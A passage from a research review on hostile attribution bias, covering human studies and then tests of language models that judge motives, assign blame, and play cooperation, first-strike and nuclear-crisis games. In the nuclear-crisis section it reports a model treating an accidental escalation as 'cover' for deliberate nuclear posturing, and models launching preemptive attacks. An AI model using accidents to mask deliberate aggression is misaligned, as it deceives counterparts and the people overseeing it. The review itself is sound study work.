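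*Social Information Processing and Aggressive Behavior in Early Childhood* found that just over two-thirds of the Brazilian children it studied saw hostile intent at age four, and that these children were no more aggressive than the others at six or seven. Perhaps most children assume hostility at first and grow out of it. *Was it meant to be mean?* explores the related idea that children who do not yet understand false beliefs judge an act by its outcome. These children resemble the learning programs that track only the moves an agent makes and cannot represent a move made by mistake.

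The best test is to change the bias and see whether aggression changes too. An American program called Fast Track worked with aggressive children from the age of six. In a randomized trial, children in the program committed fewer crimes and had fewer psychiatric problems 20 years later than the control group. Dodge credits much of the effect to changes in how the children processed social information. But Fast Track had several components and also drew on research into parenting, schoolwork and friendships, so the trial does not isolate the effect of attribution.

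A narrower kind of training has people practice choosing harmless interpretations of ambiguous scenes. *The effects of cognitive bias modification on hostile interpretation bias* (2024) combined 16 randomized studies with 1,449 participants. The training reduced hostile interpretations by 0.62 standard deviations, but the effect was significant only on tests that resembled the training. Aggression fell by 0.28 standard deviations, but this effect was significant only when people rated themselves, and they may have guessed what the researchers hoped to find. On other measures of aggression, the effect was small and disappeared when the reviewers excluded one study with an exceptionally large result. Some other reviewers judge the training more favorably, but these results make it hard to argue that correcting a hostile interpretation is enough to make someone less aggressive.

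*The Independent and Combined Roles of Attentional and Interpretative Biases* (Puzzo, Hamid‐Saifullah and colleagues, 2026) tests whether the first two steps have to go wrong together. The researchers measured how strongly angry faces held people's attention and how readily people matched ambiguous situations with hostile words. Then 53 adults played a reaction game against a fictitious opponent, setting the volume and length of an unpleasant noise the opponent would hear after losing a round. The opponent's own settings became harsher as the game went on.

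Hostile interpretation correlated with self-reported aggression (0.36 among all 67 participants) but not with how harsh a noise people chose. People with both biases chose the harshest noise under strong provocation, but under weak provocation the biases did not predict the noise, either alone or together.

This fits the idea that the steps build on each other, but one small study is weak support. The measure of attention is also doubtful, because it relies on angry faces being easier to notice in a rapid series of pictures, and on average the participants missed them more often than neutral ones. Players also saw the opponent's settings before each round, so they had little doubt about who had chosen the noise. The game is therefore a better measure of how people respond to open provocation than of whether they mistake accidents for attacks.

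### Judging intent in a hurry

Most of these studies examine differences between people. Evelyn Rosset, however, proposed in 2008 that everyone shares an intentionality bias, in which people first treat any action as deliberate and need further thought to see it as an accident. The bias applies to good deeds as well as bad ones, so it is not specifically hostile, but it would make accidental harm look like an attack.

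In Rosset's first study, people read sentences such as "He set the house on fire" and decided whether the person had acted on purpose or by accident. Those who had to answer quickly chose "on purpose" more often. In the second, people described the actions in their own words, without a reminder that accidents were possible, and interpreted more of them as deliberate than people in the first study had. In the third, people remembered accidental acts better after judging whether they were intentional than after judging whether they were pleasant. Rosset took this as a sign that recognizing an accident requires extra thought.

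Time pressure can also produce the first result by making people guess. If people with time to think call 20% of the acts deliberate, and people in a hurry answer the same way except that they guess at random on a fifth of the sentences, the hurried group will call 26% deliberate even if it has no bias toward seeing intention. A good check is to include plainly deliberate acts, because random guessing would make people call more of those acts accidental. Rosset included sentences with obvious answers. The wording of a short sentence may also affect the answers, since "he set the house on fire" suggests a person doing something to a house, while "the house caught fire" does not.

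Later results are mixed. Laurent Bègue and colleagues reported in 2010 that men who had drunk alcohol judged more acts to be deliberate than sober men did, as one would expect if recognizing an accident takes effort. In 2012, James Hughes and colleagues published evidence against a general preference for intentional explanations. The safest conclusion is that hurried or impaired people are less likely to consider that an act was an accident, at least when the description doesn't mention that possibility. It is much less certain that people start by assuming every action is intentional.

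### Suspecting an agent where there is none

An observer can also see an agent where there was none, and blame a falling branch on a prowler. The anthropologist Stewart Guthrie argued that people are inclined to make this mistake because it is usually safer than missing a real agent, as when a hiker takes a boulder for a bear. Guthrie's argument is a version of error management theory, described earlier. In 2000, the psychologist Justin Barrett named the supposed mechanism the hyperactive agent detection device and used it to help explain belief in gods and spirits.

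In 1944, Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed students a short film in which they had made two triangles and a disc move around a box as if chasing and fighting. Nearly all the students described it as a story about living beings. The result shows that people readily recognize movements typical of agents, which is different from seeing agents in random noise.

The evolutionary argument implies that danger should make the mechanism more sensitive, so frightened people should make more false detections. David Maij, Hein van Schie and Michiel van Elk tested this directly in a series of experiments published in 2019. In some of them, people looked for a walking human figure among moving dots. The researchers found little evidence that threat made people see figures that weren't there.

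Critics offer explanations that require no special detector. Marc Andersen argues that perception combines expectations with sensory input, so people who expect company will sometimes see it when the light is poor. Andersen and colleagues had people explore a virtual forest, and those who expected to meet someone reported more encounters that had not happened. Neil Van Leeuwen and van Elk suggest that people first learn about spirits from their culture, then seek out places and situations where they might sense one. McKay and Efferson's objection to error management applies here too, because a hiker can back away from a dark shape while believing it is probably a boulder.

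If the critics are right, false detections depend mainly on a person's prior and the quality of the evidence, so better information about how common prowlers are would reduce them. Such information would do little if evolution had instead made people oversensitive to signs of a prowler.

### Games in which players can see intentions

In a game with execution noise, the computer records which move each player chose, so the other person's intention is defined, unlike in stories and recordings. Rand, Fudenberg and Dreber (2015), in *It's the thought that counts*, used such a game to test what happens when players can also see which move the other person intended.

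The participants played repeated prisoner's dilemmas in which cooperating took 2 points from a player and gave the partner either 3 or 8. After each round, the game continued with a probability of 7/8. In the noisy versions, one move in eight was switched to its opposite. Some players saw only the partner's actual move, while others also saw the intended one. The table shows how often players cooperated in their last four games, when they had some experience.

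| Version | Partner gains 3 | Partner gains 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Noise, intentions hidden | 32% | 59% |
| Noise, intentions visible | 60% | 75% |
| No noise | 49% | 78% |

Seeing their partner's intended moves brought players' cooperation back to roughly the level of games without noise. When the partner's intended and actual moves differed, players responded to the intended one 82% of the time.

The exceptions depended on the payoffs. When cooperation was worth less, an estimated 15% of players used a strategy that punished repeated defections even if some were visibly accidental. They may have disliked falling behind, or feared that the partner would expect punishment and defect first. When cooperation was worth more, about 19% excused a partner who had tried to defect but cooperated by mistake.

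Visible intentions did not make players more lenient in general. In the games where cooperation was worth more, players who saw a first defection after steady cooperation kept cooperating 66% of the time when intentions were hidden and 55% when they were visible. When cooperation was worth less, the figures were 29% and 28%. This makes sense, because a player who can see that a defection was deliberate has no reason to give the partner the benefit of the doubt. Players also used simpler strategies, since they no longer had to infer the partner's intentions from several past rounds. Rand and colleagues found no clear effect on forgiveness, defined as returning to cooperation after punishing.

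There is little evidence that hostile misreadings caused the low cooperation in the hidden version, since the players' suspicion was mostly reasonable given the information they lacked. In the games where cooperation was worth more, 76% of players chose to cooperate in the first round. Of 1,000 players in these games, 95 would defect by accident and 210 on purpose, so a player who took a first-round defection as deliberate would be right 69% of the time. In the other games, where 54% chose to cooperate at first, the figure is 86%. Always defecting was also the most profitable strategy in those games when intentions were hidden.

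Rand and colleagues did not randomly assign players to the hidden or visible version, because all of the data for the hidden version came from an earlier study. This weakens the comparison, but the differences are large and appear with both sets of payoffs.

In a follow-up with 96 people online, the researchers varied only how they described the noise. Participants rated how intentional a defection was when the player had chosen to cooperate. On a scale from 1 to 7, the average rating was 2.3 when the instructions called the noise an error and 3.3 when they presented the outcome as a lottery. People assign more intent to the same accident when it looks like a risk the player took.

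### What might apply to programs

The psychologists say little about programs. Dodge traces the steps of social information processing to Herbert Simon's account of how people solve problems, and mentions that others have cited it as a basis for artificial intelligence. This shared origin is a reason to look for errors at the same steps in programs, but it isn't evidence that programs make them.

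Some causes of the human bias have no obvious counterpart in a program. Dodge describes a racing heart, rage and a surge of testosterone, as well as a history of harsh parenting or rejection by other children. If anger makes the link so strong in live encounters, that result is weak evidence about software. Training partners could act like upbringing by giving a program a prior that does not fit the agents it meets later. It is still unclear whether the program would then see too much hostility or too little, since language models sometimes attribute too little malice.

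Other causes would affect any agent that has to interpret ambiguous acts. A person or program that sees only the executed move needs a prior to judge it. Either can also judge too quickly, miss the cue that would have revealed an accident, or keep a conclusion after discarding the evidence. The vending-machine agent made two of these mistakes, neither of which requires anger, when it checked its stock too early and then relied on its own verdict.

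## Language models judging intent, accident and blame in written cases

Researchers can give language models the kind of short stories that psychologists use to test children for hostile attribution bias. In the most detailed recent study, the models attributed less malice than people did.

### The whistleblower's motives

*Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (Wu and Shi, 2026) uses a story from a German survey. A physician, Dr Schmitt, bills an insurer for treatments that never took place. A colleague, Dr Bauer, finds out and either tells nobody or reports it to the clinic's compliance office, the authorities or a national newspaper. Readers rate twelve statements about Bauer's motives from 1 to 6, three each about duty, concern for others, self-interest and a wish to harm or humiliate someone. The story gives no reason for Bauer's choice, so there is no correct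 rating.

The psychologist Franziska Brotzeller and colleagues had already collected ratings from two groups of 125 and 742 people. Wu and Shi gave the same statements to Gemma 4 12B, a small open model, and to four Claude models (Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1). Gemma rated the wish to harm 0.47 to 0.97 points lower than people did. When Bauer reported the fraud, the Claude models rated this wish 0.08 to 1.71 points lower than people did. In that case, all five models also rated Bauer as less selfish and more concerned for others than people did.

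Gemma rated a Bauer who stayed silent below the human average on all four motives, including the two good ones, so its ratings were not always favorable. The prompt told each model to answer as a member of the public of a given age and gender, so a low rating may reflect the model's prediction of how such a person would answer.

In a second test, Gemma wrote its own answers. In an earlier study by Brotzeller and colleagues, 201 people read about Stephan, an insurance employee who learns that colleagues have misled customers, and wrote why they thought he acted as he did. Gemma completed the sentence "Stephan acted this way because he wanted to" 100 times for each version of the story. Claude Sonnet 5.5 then sorted all the answers by motive without being told which ones people had written. The table shows how many answers named a wish to harm, embarrass or get back at the colleagues.

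| What Stephan did | People | Gemma | Gemma, irrelevant sentence added | Gemma, grudge added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Told nobody | 8.5% | 0% | 0% | 69% |
| Reported it internally | 11.8% | 0% | 0% | 61% |
| Told the regulator | 9.3% | 0% | 0% | 55% |
| Told a newspaper | 16.3% | 1% | 7% | 93% |

Gemma can attribute malice, but it hardly ever did so until the story supplied a reason. Wu and Shi call this charitable by default. However, no human participants read the version with the grudge, so the last column could show a sensible response or an overreaction. A model that assumes malice only when given a cue could still misjudge many harmless people who happen to have a grudge.

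The irrelevant sentence about Stephan moving an armchair had large effects on other motives. When Stephan reported internally, the share of answers naming duty rose from 35% to 72%. When he went to a newspaper, that share fell from 25% to 2%. The exact percentages for good motives are therefore sensitive to irrelevant details, but answers still almost never named malice.

Wu and Dreher (2026), in *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, had found a similar pattern in five other models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models broadly agreed with people about which of Bauer's choices showed better character. But people rated his wish to harm 0.66 points higher when he reported than when he stayed silent, while the same difference in the models' ratings ranged from −0.38 to +0.49. In four of the five models, the rating of his wish to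 harm was also less closely tied to the verdict on his character than it was in people. The verdicts alone would not have revealed either difference.

### Whether models hide malice they detect

A model might rate malice low because it detects little, or because training has taught it not to accuse people. Wu and Shi used linear probes on Gemma to distinguish these explanations. As a language model processes text, it computes numbers called activations. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results. Researchers choose the weights so that the total is high for one kind of text and low for another. If the probe also works on new texts, the activations contain information that distinguishes the two kinds, regardless of what the model writes.

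Wu and Shi trained the probes on 70 everyday events, each written in four versions that state different motives. They then applied each probe at the point where Gemma was about to rate Bauer. To compare the probe's reading with the rating, they put both on a scale where 1 matches the level for texts that state the motive and 0 matches the level for texts that state an opposite one. These are the results when Bauer went to the authorities.

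| Motive | Probe reading | Gemma's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Duty | 0.66 | 1.26 |
| Concern for others | 0.08 | 0.75 |
| Self-interest | −0.15 | −0.17 |
| Wish to harm | 0.16 | 0.01 |

Gemma's ratings were well above the probes' readings for the two good motives, but the differences for the two bad ones were small enough to be chance. The harm probe would probably have detected malice if Gemma had represented it, because its reading rose to between 0.90 and 1.01 when the story stated that Bauer wanted to harm Schmitt. Wu and Shi conclude that Gemma exaggerates virtue when it answers but does not suppress malice.

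The evidence on suppression is inconclusive, since the data are consistent with either no suppression or a moderate amount. The probe reading for harm was higher than the rating by 0.12 for internal reports and by 0.15 for reports to the authorities. Those gaps are roughly 0.3 to 0.4 points on the survey's scale, which is not trivial when the ratings fell 0.47 to 0.97 points below human ratings. A linear probe can also miss information that the activations hold in another form, and Wu and Shi had no access to the Claude models' activations.

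Wu and Shi also changed Gemma's activations directly, by adding part of the difference between its activations on texts about wanting to harm and on texts about duty. When they added 88% of that difference, Gemma's average rating for harm matched the human average. Its rating for self-interest also rose almost to the human level, but its overestimate of concern for others grew from 0.53 to 0.78 points. They warn that a remedy applied only to a model's answers could make it mention malice more often without changing its internal representations.

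### Responsibility and blame

A person can be responsible for harm without deserving much blame, for instance when someone else forced them to act. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (Yu, Kong and colleagues, 2026) tested models on both judgments with 7,639 questions in Chinese and English. In one story, a general orders an artillery strike and lets a platoon leader choose between two abandoned buildings. The general does not know that workers are cleaning one of them. The platoon leader and the soldier under his command both know, but the platoon leader orders a strike on that building anyway, and it injures the workers. The model rates each person's responsibility and blame as high, medium, low or none.

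The best of 32 models, Grok-4.3, gave the same answer as two human experts 58% of the time. Choosing at random among the four levels would give 25%. The researchers kept only the 87% of questions on which the experts agreed, so reasonable disagreement is unlikely to explain the models' errors. But answering "medium" instead of "high" counts as completely wrong, and the score does not distinguish too much blame from too little.

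Yu and colleagues also used probes on five smaller open models. The probes could often detect whether a person in the story had acted deliberately and whether they had a duty to prevent the harm, with close to 90% accuracy in the better models (chance is 50%). They were less accurate at detecting whether the person had foreseen the harm. Shifting the activations along the direction for either deliberateness or duty changed the models' judgments of responsibility and blame as psychological theory predicts.

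That weakness matters for telling accidents from attacks. The general and the platoon leader both ordered the strike deliberately, meaning that they chose to order it, not that they wanted its result. They differed mainly in what they knew about the workers.

*The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026), which concerns healthcare decisions, finds that models and people largely agree on whether patients are responsible for their harmful behavior. However, the models were substantially less likely to say that the patients were at fault.

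### Accidents and failed attempts

A single story about harm cannot show whether a model is judging the intention or the outcome. Moral psychologists separate the two by varying both, as in a well-known example where Grace puts white powder in a friend's coffee.

| | The powder is sugar | The powder is poison |
|---|---|---|
| Grace thinks it is sugar | No harm | Accidental harm |
| Grace thinks it is poison | Attempted harm | Deliberate harm |

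Adults usually judge a failed attempt to harm someone more harshly than an accident that does harm. An observer that judged only by outcomes would do the reverse, like the young children described earlier who do not yet understand false beliefs. Every story in Yu and colleagues' benchmark ends in harm, so the benchmark has no failed attempts to compare with accidents.

Some research asks whether people and models judge side effects to be intentional. In 2003, the philosopher Joshua Knobe described a company chairman who is told that a profitable program will harm the environment, says he doesn't care, and approves it. Most people said he harmed the environment intentionally. When the program would help the environment instead, few said he helped it intentionally. *Analysing Moral Bias in Finetuned LLMs through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) reports a similar asymmetry in models trained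 further after their initial training on text, and hardly any in models without that further training.

Here a bad outcome makes a model more likely to call the act intentional, in contrast to the charitable judgments in the whistleblower study. But the chairman knows about the damage in advance, so the result may not apply to real accidents.

*Procedural Dilemma Generation for Evaluating Moral Reasoning in Humans and Language Models* (2024) compared people with GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 on ten stories. People rated harm as more intended when it was avoidable and was a means to a goal rather than a side effect. Both models' ratings of intention correlated positively with people's, but the two models' ratings correlated much less with each other on intention (0.30) than on whether the act was permissible (0.63). Both models are now old, but this difference is another reason to ask about intent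 separately.

### Anger and gender

A model's judgment can also depend on factors unrelated to what the person intended. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) induced anger in Qwen3-4B, a small reasoning model, either by telling it to simulate the feeling or by adding a pattern associated with anger to its activations. The model then chose more severe punishments in legal cases, as angry people do.

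This is closer to disproportion than to misattributed intent, because the researchers report a change in how severely the model punished, not in its beliefs about motives. Telling a model to feel an emotion can also produce an exaggerated response. When the researchers prompted Qwen3 with mild fear, it never chose to gamble, whereas adding a fear pattern to its activations had a more gradual effect.

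Sharma, Gaikwad and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Show a 'Women-Are-Wonderful' Effect in Blame Attribution*, tested how gender affects the blame models assign. They made four versions of each of 11,270 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were at fault, varying the gender of the writer and of the other person. In one post, a man refuses to move near his partner's university because the degree seems unlikely to justify the expense. Three of the four models excused him when the partner was a man and blamed him when the partner was a woman.

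Making the writer a woman lowered the writer's odds of being blamed by 9% to 52%, depending on the model. Making the other person a woman multiplied those odds by 2.7 to 9.2. But most posts received the same verdict in every version, and the net shift in women's favor was only 1.7% to 5.2% of comparisons.

Changing one person's gender in a romantic conflict also changes whether the couple is of the same sex, but a female counterpart still roughly doubled to quadrupled the odds of blame in posts that were not about romance. The models rated female counterparts as more harmed and more deserving of sympathy. Sharma and colleagues did not ask them whether the writer had meant harm, so the models may have judged the same conduct more damaging without thinking it more malicious.

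### Unintended insults

Earlier tests measured whether models could recognize an unintended offense. Strachan, Albergo and colleagues used stories about a faux pas in *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (2024). In one story, Jill has just put up new curtains when her friend Lisa comes in, calls them horrible and says she hopes Jill will get new ones. The key question is whether Lisa knew the curtains were new, and the expected answer is no.

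GPT-4 correctly identified that Jill would be hurt, but it often replied that the story did not make clear what Lisa knew, and it scored below people. When asked whether it was more likely that Lisa knew or didn't know, GPT-4 answered correctly every time, so it could work out the likeliest explanation but often did not commit to it unless asked to choose.

LLaMA2-70B, an open model, scored higher than people on the original question, but this was misleading because the correct answer was always that the speaker didn't know. The researchers wrote new stories in which the speaker's words suggested knowledge, ignorance or neither. People and GPT-4 adjusted their answers to all three kinds, but LLaMA2-70B did not distinguish stories that implied knowledge from neutral ones. A test that contains only accidents or only deliberate attacks can't show whether a model distinguishes them, because a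 model that gives the same answer every time can pass.

### Expecting people to be rational

An observer can also misjudge accidents by assuming that people make few mistakes. *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2024) compared the predictions of models such as GPT-4o with a large dataset of human decisions. The models expected people to choose the option with the best average payoff more consistently than people did. But when the models inferred something about a person from that person's choices, their inferences closely matched those of human observers, who also tend to assume that others act rationally.

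Wu and Shi see a parallel with their own results, since the models idealize people in both cases. But when an observer judges an ambiguous harmful act, expecting good motives can make an accident seem more likely, while expecting competence can make it seem less likely, as it did for the guard who assumed that couriers almost never take a wrong step. Liu and colleagues did not study harmful acts, so it is unknown which assumption would have the stronger effect.

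Newer models may be more consistent than the people they judge. Tak and colleagues found that when models reasoned before answering, their own choices came closer to maximizing the average payoff. If a model predicts people's choices from what it would do in their place, better reasoning could lead it to expect people to maximize the average payoff more than they do. This is a guess, because Tak and colleagues measured the models' own choices, not their predictions about people.

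### Judging without a stake

In all these tests the model is a bystander. It loses nothing by trusting a malicious person and gains nothing by accusing one, so its answers don't reveal its decision threshold. Strachan and colleagues make a related point about GPT-4's caution, which is that people have to settle on an explanation because they must decide whether to fight, flee or cooperate, while a model answering a questionnaire can leave the matter open.

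Wu and Dreher varied how close the reader was to the events. In one version of the whistleblower story, the events had recently happened on the reader's own team, and in the other, the reader had heard about them later. The reader was not a victim in either version. People who read the second version rated duty 0.34 points lower than people who read the first, while the models' ratings differed by at most 0.07 points. The two human groups also differed in age and in how they were recruited, so this is weak evidence that distance affects people more than models.

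The story also states that Dr Bauer passed on the information, whereas the agents that assumed sabotage had to find out first whether anyone had done anything. Most of the models in Wu and Shi's study also gave their ratings without reasoning first, while an agent at work may reason at length and build on its earlier suspicions.

A more direct test would make the model the injured party. Researchers could give it a budget, have a colleague do something ambiguous that uses up part of the money, and let the model ask for an explanation, accept the loss or retaliate. They could also ask it why the colleague acted that way, to check whether a model that is charitable about Dr Bauer is still charitable when it has lost money itself.

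## Language models playing games of trust and first strike

A language model that misjudges another player in a game can lose points, unlike a bystander judging a written case. However, a model may also defect or attack without having misjudged anyone, because that is how it plays. One way to distinguish the two is to tell the model the truth about the other player. If it retaliates anyway, a false belief was probably not the reason.

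### After a single defection

In *Playing repeated games with large language models* (final version 2025), Akata, Schulz and colleagues had GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, play a prisoner's dilemma and told it the game would last ten rounds. Mutual cooperation gave each player 8 points and mutual defection gave each 5, while a lone defector got 10 and the other player got nothing. One opponent defected in the first round and cooperated in the other nine. GPT-4 cooperated in the first round and defected in every later round.

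This looks like a grudge, but it raised GPT-4's score. GPT-4 earned 90 points, and would have earned 72 if it had kept cooperating after the defection. When the researchers told it that the other player would defect once and otherwise cooperate, it defected in all ten rounds. So GPT-4 could keep defecting without expecting further defections. Seeking a higher score doesn't fully explain its play either, because it cooperated throughout with a player that never defected, although constant defection would have raised its score from 80 to 100.

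When Akata and colleagues also told GPT-4 that the other player sometimes makes mistakes, it resumed cooperating in round 3, according to the 2023 version of their study. If it defected only in round 2, it earned 74 points, fewer than it would have earned by continuing to defect. GPT-4 may have assumed bad intent until it was told about mistakes. But it answered only with the letter of its move, so there is no record of what it believed, and the mention of mistakes may also have hinted that it was expected to forgive. The opponent was designed to defect in the first round, so if GPT-4 took the defection for an accident, it judged the other player's intent too charitably.

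### Two meanings of forgiveness

*Nicer Than Humans* (Fontana, Pierri and Aiello, 2024) tested three other models from that period over 100 rounds, against opponents that cooperated at random with a fixed probability. The paper's retaliation score is the share of unprovoked defections that a model answers with a defection in the next round. Its forgiveness score falls when a model keeps defecting after the opponent resumes cooperating.

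*Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models through the Lens of Game Theory* (Singh, Radhakrishna and Gulwani, 2025) defines forgiveness as cooperating in the round right after the other player defects, so any defection that a model doesn't forgive counts as retaliation. Tit-for-tat never forgives by this definition, but it is forgiving by Fontana and colleagues' definition because it returns to cooperating as soon as the other player does.

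In Fontana and colleagues' games, Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 were forgiving when the opponent defected in fewer than 30% of rounds. Llama 3 cooperated almost all the time with an opponent that never defected, but in fewer than 30% of rounds with any opponent that did. Its play resembled grim trigger, a strategy that cooperates until the first defection and then defects forever. Against an opponent that defects in 10% of rounds, grim trigger cooperates for about ten rounds on average.

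The opponents in these games chose at random whatever the model did, so defecting always earned more than cooperating. Llama 3's play may look like a refusal to ever forgive a single defection, but it was close to the most profitable available, and the forgiving models earned fewer points. These results don't show how the models interpreted a defection.

Fontana and colleagues tested whether the models could read the record of the game by asking questions such as what a player did in a given round. Accuracy was mostly between 80% and 100%, but Llama 2 still had trouble with long records. It learned within about ten rounds to defect against a player that always defected, and it kept defecting when it saw only the last ten rounds. When it saw the full history, it drifted back to complete cooperation after round 50.

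Singh and colleagues entered language models in a tournament with 240 classic strategies. They report that the models did at least as well as the best of these strategies, and were "nice" (they started by cooperating), quick to retaliate and generous. They also had opponents switch strategy partway through a game. In their table, models took an average of 3.7 rounds to recover and people took 5.4, but elsewhere they conclude that models adapt more slowly. The comparison would be weak even without this contradiction, because there were only ten human participants. When a cooperative opponent began defecting, the models' cooperation dropped sharply. Singh and colleagues liken this to a reaction to betrayal, but that is their interpretation, since they recorded only moves.

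Two agents can also start retaliating against each other without any mistaken belief. *Cooperation Breakdown in LLM Agents Under Communication Delays* (2026) found that mutual cooperation fell when messages took 5 or 10 seconds to arrive and recovered at longer delays. It attributes the drop to delays tempting one agent to defect and the other responding much as tit-for-tat would. The study checks this explanation with simulated agents that hold no beliefs about each other and either play tit-for-tat or defect with a probability proportional to the delay.

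### Mistaking tit-for-tat for an enemy

The clearest case of retaliation that follows a false belief comes from *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games*, which measured beliefs and moves separately. The researchers interrupted the reasoning of a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 after every sentence with two multiple-choice questions, one about which of five strategies its opponent was using and one about whether it would cooperate or defect.

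Reasoning improved the model's play against four of the five opponents but worsened it against tit-for-tat. The probability that the model chose the best move against tit-for-tat, cooperation, fell from 71% before reasoning to 35% after. As mutual defections accumulated, the model increasingly mistook tit-for-tat for a player that always defects, and it defected more. It tended to cooperate in rounds where it identified tit-for-tat correctly. In 94.6% of the rounds where it ended up misidentifying the opponent, the correct answer had appeared earlier in the same reasoning. In one such round, the model considered tit-for-tat and then turned to the idea that the opponent was "trying to exploit my behavior".

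The mistake is partly excusable. The model saw only the last ten rounds, and once those were all mutual defections, it was in the same position as the player described earlier whose own defections confirmed its suspicion. Suppose the opponent either plays tit-for-tat or always defects. The prompt gave a 70% chance that the game would continue after each round, so trying to restore cooperation gains about 3.7 points on average against tit-for-tat and loses one point against a player that always defects. The attempt is worthwhile if the chance that the opponent plays tit-for-tat is above about 21%.

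A false belief about tit-for-tat is probably only part of the cause of these defections, because the model seems to defect whenever it is unsure. Against a player that moved at random, it named the right strategy only 26% of the time and still defected with 87% probability.

Two other studies measure beliefs in repeated games. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) uses linear probes to find out what a model has inferred about hidden features of the game, such as the opponent's strategy. As play continues, these beliefs drift away from what Bayes' rule would give. *Beyond Successful Play* compares some of the beliefs models report in hide-and-seek with the true state of a simulated opponent. Both studies measure beliefs about what the opponent is like or what it will do, which differ somewhat from beliefs about why it did something.

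### Attack or do nothing

In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, Chupilkin (2026) studied first strikes rather than defection. In each period, every player chooses to attack or do nothing, and the game ends as soon as anyone attacks. From best to worst, the outcomes for a player are attacking alone, mutual peace, mutual attack, and doing nothing while another player attacks. Unlike in the first-strike game described earlier, a player gains by attacking a peaceful neighbor, so both greed and fear are reasons to attack.

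Each of four models played 20 games in each of four versions. The games could last up to ten periods, but the players knew only that the number was uncertain, except in the version with a known end. The table shows the share of games that ended in war.

| Version | GPT-5 | Gemini | GPT-5 Mini | Claude Sonnet | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two players | 95% | 90% | 75% | 0% | 65% |
| Three players | 100% | 100% | 95% | 30% | 81% |
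| Two players, known end | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Two players, public messages | 90% | 50% | 30% | 0% | 42.5% |

Players were more aggressive in the three-player version: by Chupilkin's counts, 62% attacked at some point, compared with 49% in the two-player version. A third player would make war more likely even without this increase, because there is one more player who might attack.

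A known final period had the largest effect, for a reason familiar from game theory. In the tenth and last period there is no future peace to protect, so both players should attack. Both can foresee this, so they have no reason for restraint in the ninth period either, and so on back to the first. This reasoning leads to war without either player misjudging the other. Even Claude Sonnet, which never attacked in the basic game, went to war in every game with a known end.

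Misread moves can hardly explain the wars in the basic version either, since 51 of the 52 began in the first period, before either player had done anything the other could misinterpret. The players attacked because of the payoffs or what they expected from an unfamiliar opponent.

The timing also raises doubt about Chupilkin's explanation that messages kept the peace through signaling and reciprocity. With messaging, the number of wars in the first period fell from 51 to 33, even though players couldn't read each other's messages until the next period. Perhaps having a channel made cooperation seem expected, or a model that had just written a peaceful message was more likely to act on it. After the first period, peace almost always lasted, with or without messages.

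Each player also wrote down its reasoning, and Chupilkin sorted these entries by recurring phrases. Precautionary or preemptive reasoning made up 27.9% of entries in the basic version and 34.4% in the three-player version. These figures do not measure how often fear led to an attack, because at least 80 of the roughly 186 such entries in the basic version came from games in which nobody attacked. A peaceful game produced 20 entries, while a game with a war in the first period produced only two, so the basic version's 52 wars account for about 106 of its 666 entries.

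The entries that did precede attacks often sound more like worst-case planning than suspicion. GPT-5 wrote that "attacking guarantees I avoid the worst payoff" and called this the maximin choice, which requires no belief that the other player is hostile. Chupilkin cautions that the entries are generated text and don't directly show a model's thinking. Repeating the experiment with the payoffs of the first-strike game would leave fear as the only motive for attacking.

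### Accidents in a nuclear crisis

*AI Arms and Influence*, which placed language models in simulated nuclear crises, is the closest experiment to a direct test of misread accidents. With a small probability, the simulation replaced a model's chosen action with a more aggressive one and told only that model. Opponents attributed these accidental escalations to the model's character. Each turn, the models also predicted the opponent's next action before choosing their own, and these predictions provide a measure of expected hostility.

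The predictions show no general hostile bias. On a scale where 1,000 is all-out nuclear war, GPT-5.2 predicted actions that were on average 43 points milder than the ones its opponents took. Claude Sonnet 4 overestimated aggression by only 6 points, and Gemini 3 Flash by 55. These averages cover every turn, so a model could be unbiased overall and still overreact to accidents. The evidence on reactions to accidents consists of quoted remarks. A better test would compare the predictions that follow an accidental escalation with those that follow a deliberate one of the same size.

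Some models also took advantage of their own accidents. Claude wrote that one accident "may actually provide cover for this deliberate nuclear posturing". An opponent that mistook this accident for aggression would still have been right about what Claude planned next.

In one scenario, both sides received a warning of an imminent first strike. Gemini launched an all-out nuclear attack by the fourth turn, writing that "the window for preemptive action is closing". Claude, given the same warning, noted significant gaps in the intelligence, began without escalating, and eventually won. Gemini attacked preemptively and stated a belief about the enemy's plans, but the scenario had suggested that belief.

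A small experiment on a personal blog had the opposite result. In *Teaching AI Agents to Play Nice*, cortwave let models talk before a repeated game, and they agreed to cooperate and did. When cortwave then gave each cooperative move a 10% chance of turning into cheating, the models became more cooperative, and reasoned that an opponent who cheated probably had not meant to. Since only cooperative moves could go wrong, that conclusion is correct if the opponent was more than 91% likely to intend cooperation before the move was seen. That much trust is reasonable for a partner that has kept its word for several rounds, but the nuclear rivals had much less reason for it.

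This evidence is informal, and neither experiment tests the question directly. An experimenter could stop the game after each altered move, ask the other player how likely it is that the move was an accident, and compare the answer with the true probability.

### Overreacting to a group

Models can also destabilize a group whose members share a goal. In *High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination* (Maini, Goldstone and Tiganj, 2026), two to 17 players each pick a number, trying to make the total match a hidden target. They cannot talk or see one another's choices. After each round, they learn only whether the total was too high or too low, and in some games by how much.

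If three players' numbers add up to 30 more than the target and each player subtracts 30, the new total is 60 too low. People were cautious, and their groups corrected about 77% of the error on average. Groups of models, which included DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3.3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, corrected about 139%, so they would turn a total 30 too high into one about 12 too low. The models also kept changing their numbers as the group got close to the target. No model ever kept the same number for an entire game, but 19% of people in large groups did, which made the total easier for the others to control.

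When small groups learned only the direction of the error, models that reasoned before answering needed fewer rounds than people, about seven or eight compared with about nine. But people gained much more from learning the exact error and, unlike most models, improved from game to game.

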